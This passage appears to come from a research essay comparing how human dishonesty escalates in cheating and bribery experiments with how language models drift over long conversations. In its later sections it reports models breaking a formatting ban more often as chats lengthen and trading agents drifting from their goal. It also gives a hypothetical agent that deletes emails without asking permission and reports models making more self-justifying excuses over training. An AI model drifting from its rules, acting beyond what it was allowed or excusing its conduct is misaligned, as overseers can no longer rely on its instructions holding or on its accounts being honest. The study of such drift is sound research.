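Reeck and Ariely also ran three experiments of their own with a similar dots task. Between 19% and 53% of participants eventually cheated constantly. In the first experiment, on rounds where they could lie, these participants took an average of 0.66 seconds to answer before they began cheating constantly and 0.39 seconds afterwards. Reeck and Ariely infer that they had stopped deliberating. That is plausible, but giving the same answer every time is quicker anyway. In the other two experiments, at least one person cheated constantly from the first round, without any gradual increase.

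Other experiments have found more corruption when temptation is sudden than when it is gradual. Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues ran four experiments on whether severe corruption develops gradually or abruptly (*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*). In one, described in Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, 86 students played the head of a construction company dealing with a public official. Some could first invite the official to a banquet and later offer a private vacation, while others could offer the vacation immediately. The odds of offering the vacation were 4.82 times as high in the second group. For example, if 20% of the first group had offered it, about 55% of the second group would have.

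The two results may be compatible. The banquet already gave the company an advantage, so students who had offered it had less need for a bigger bribe. In the dots task, each small lie earned little, and people had to keep lying to earn more.

Garrett's and Reeck's studies are also not fully independent, because Dan Ariely worked on both. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 99 articles from the wider field and estimated that few of their findings would replicate. Gradual escalation probably happens in some people and situations, but it is unclear how common it is.

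### Why drift in models is different

If people escalate because lying feels less bad each time, their dishonesty should grow mainly when they have something to gain. But models drift even when they gain nothing. For example, Mistral Large 3 broke the ban on bullet points more often as conversations got longer, although bullet points earned it no reward.

People who slide into cheating still know the rule. In Reeck and Ariely's third experiment, constant cheaters rated their own behavior as less ethical than other participants rated theirs. Restoring a rule can solve the problem for an agent whose summary dropped it, but a person who already knows the rule may need different help. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which thinking about risks and bad outcomes just before a chance to cheat prevented cheating.

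People and models may also respond differently to seeing their own past behavior. In Reeck and Ariely's third experiment, 45% of participants who saw their total earnings after each round ended up cheating constantly, compared with 10% of those who saw how many times they had chosen each side. But when Arike and colleagues let trading agents see more of their own earlier replies, the agents seemed to drift further from their goal.

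This difference may come from the form of the record. A tally makes a pattern obvious, while a series of old replies gives a model examples to copy. Researchers could test this by adding a tally to an agent's context, such as "14 emails deleted, permission requested for 0", and checking whether the agent starts asking for permission again.

Inherited drift, in which models continue in a wrong direction after earlier steps they did not take themselves, is the clearest sign that models can drift without anything like fading guilt. Self-justification has a closer counterpart in models. Howe and Carroll found that excuses became more common, but over the course of training, not during a single conversation.

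The penny-jar task could help separate these causes. Researchers could have a model give advice for 60 rounds, with its earlier answers either visible or removed, and with exaggeration either helping it reach its goal or not. If exaggeration grew whenever the earlier answers were visible, even when it didn't help, the model would probably be copying its earlier answers. If exaggeration grew only when it helped, the pattern would look more like the human one.
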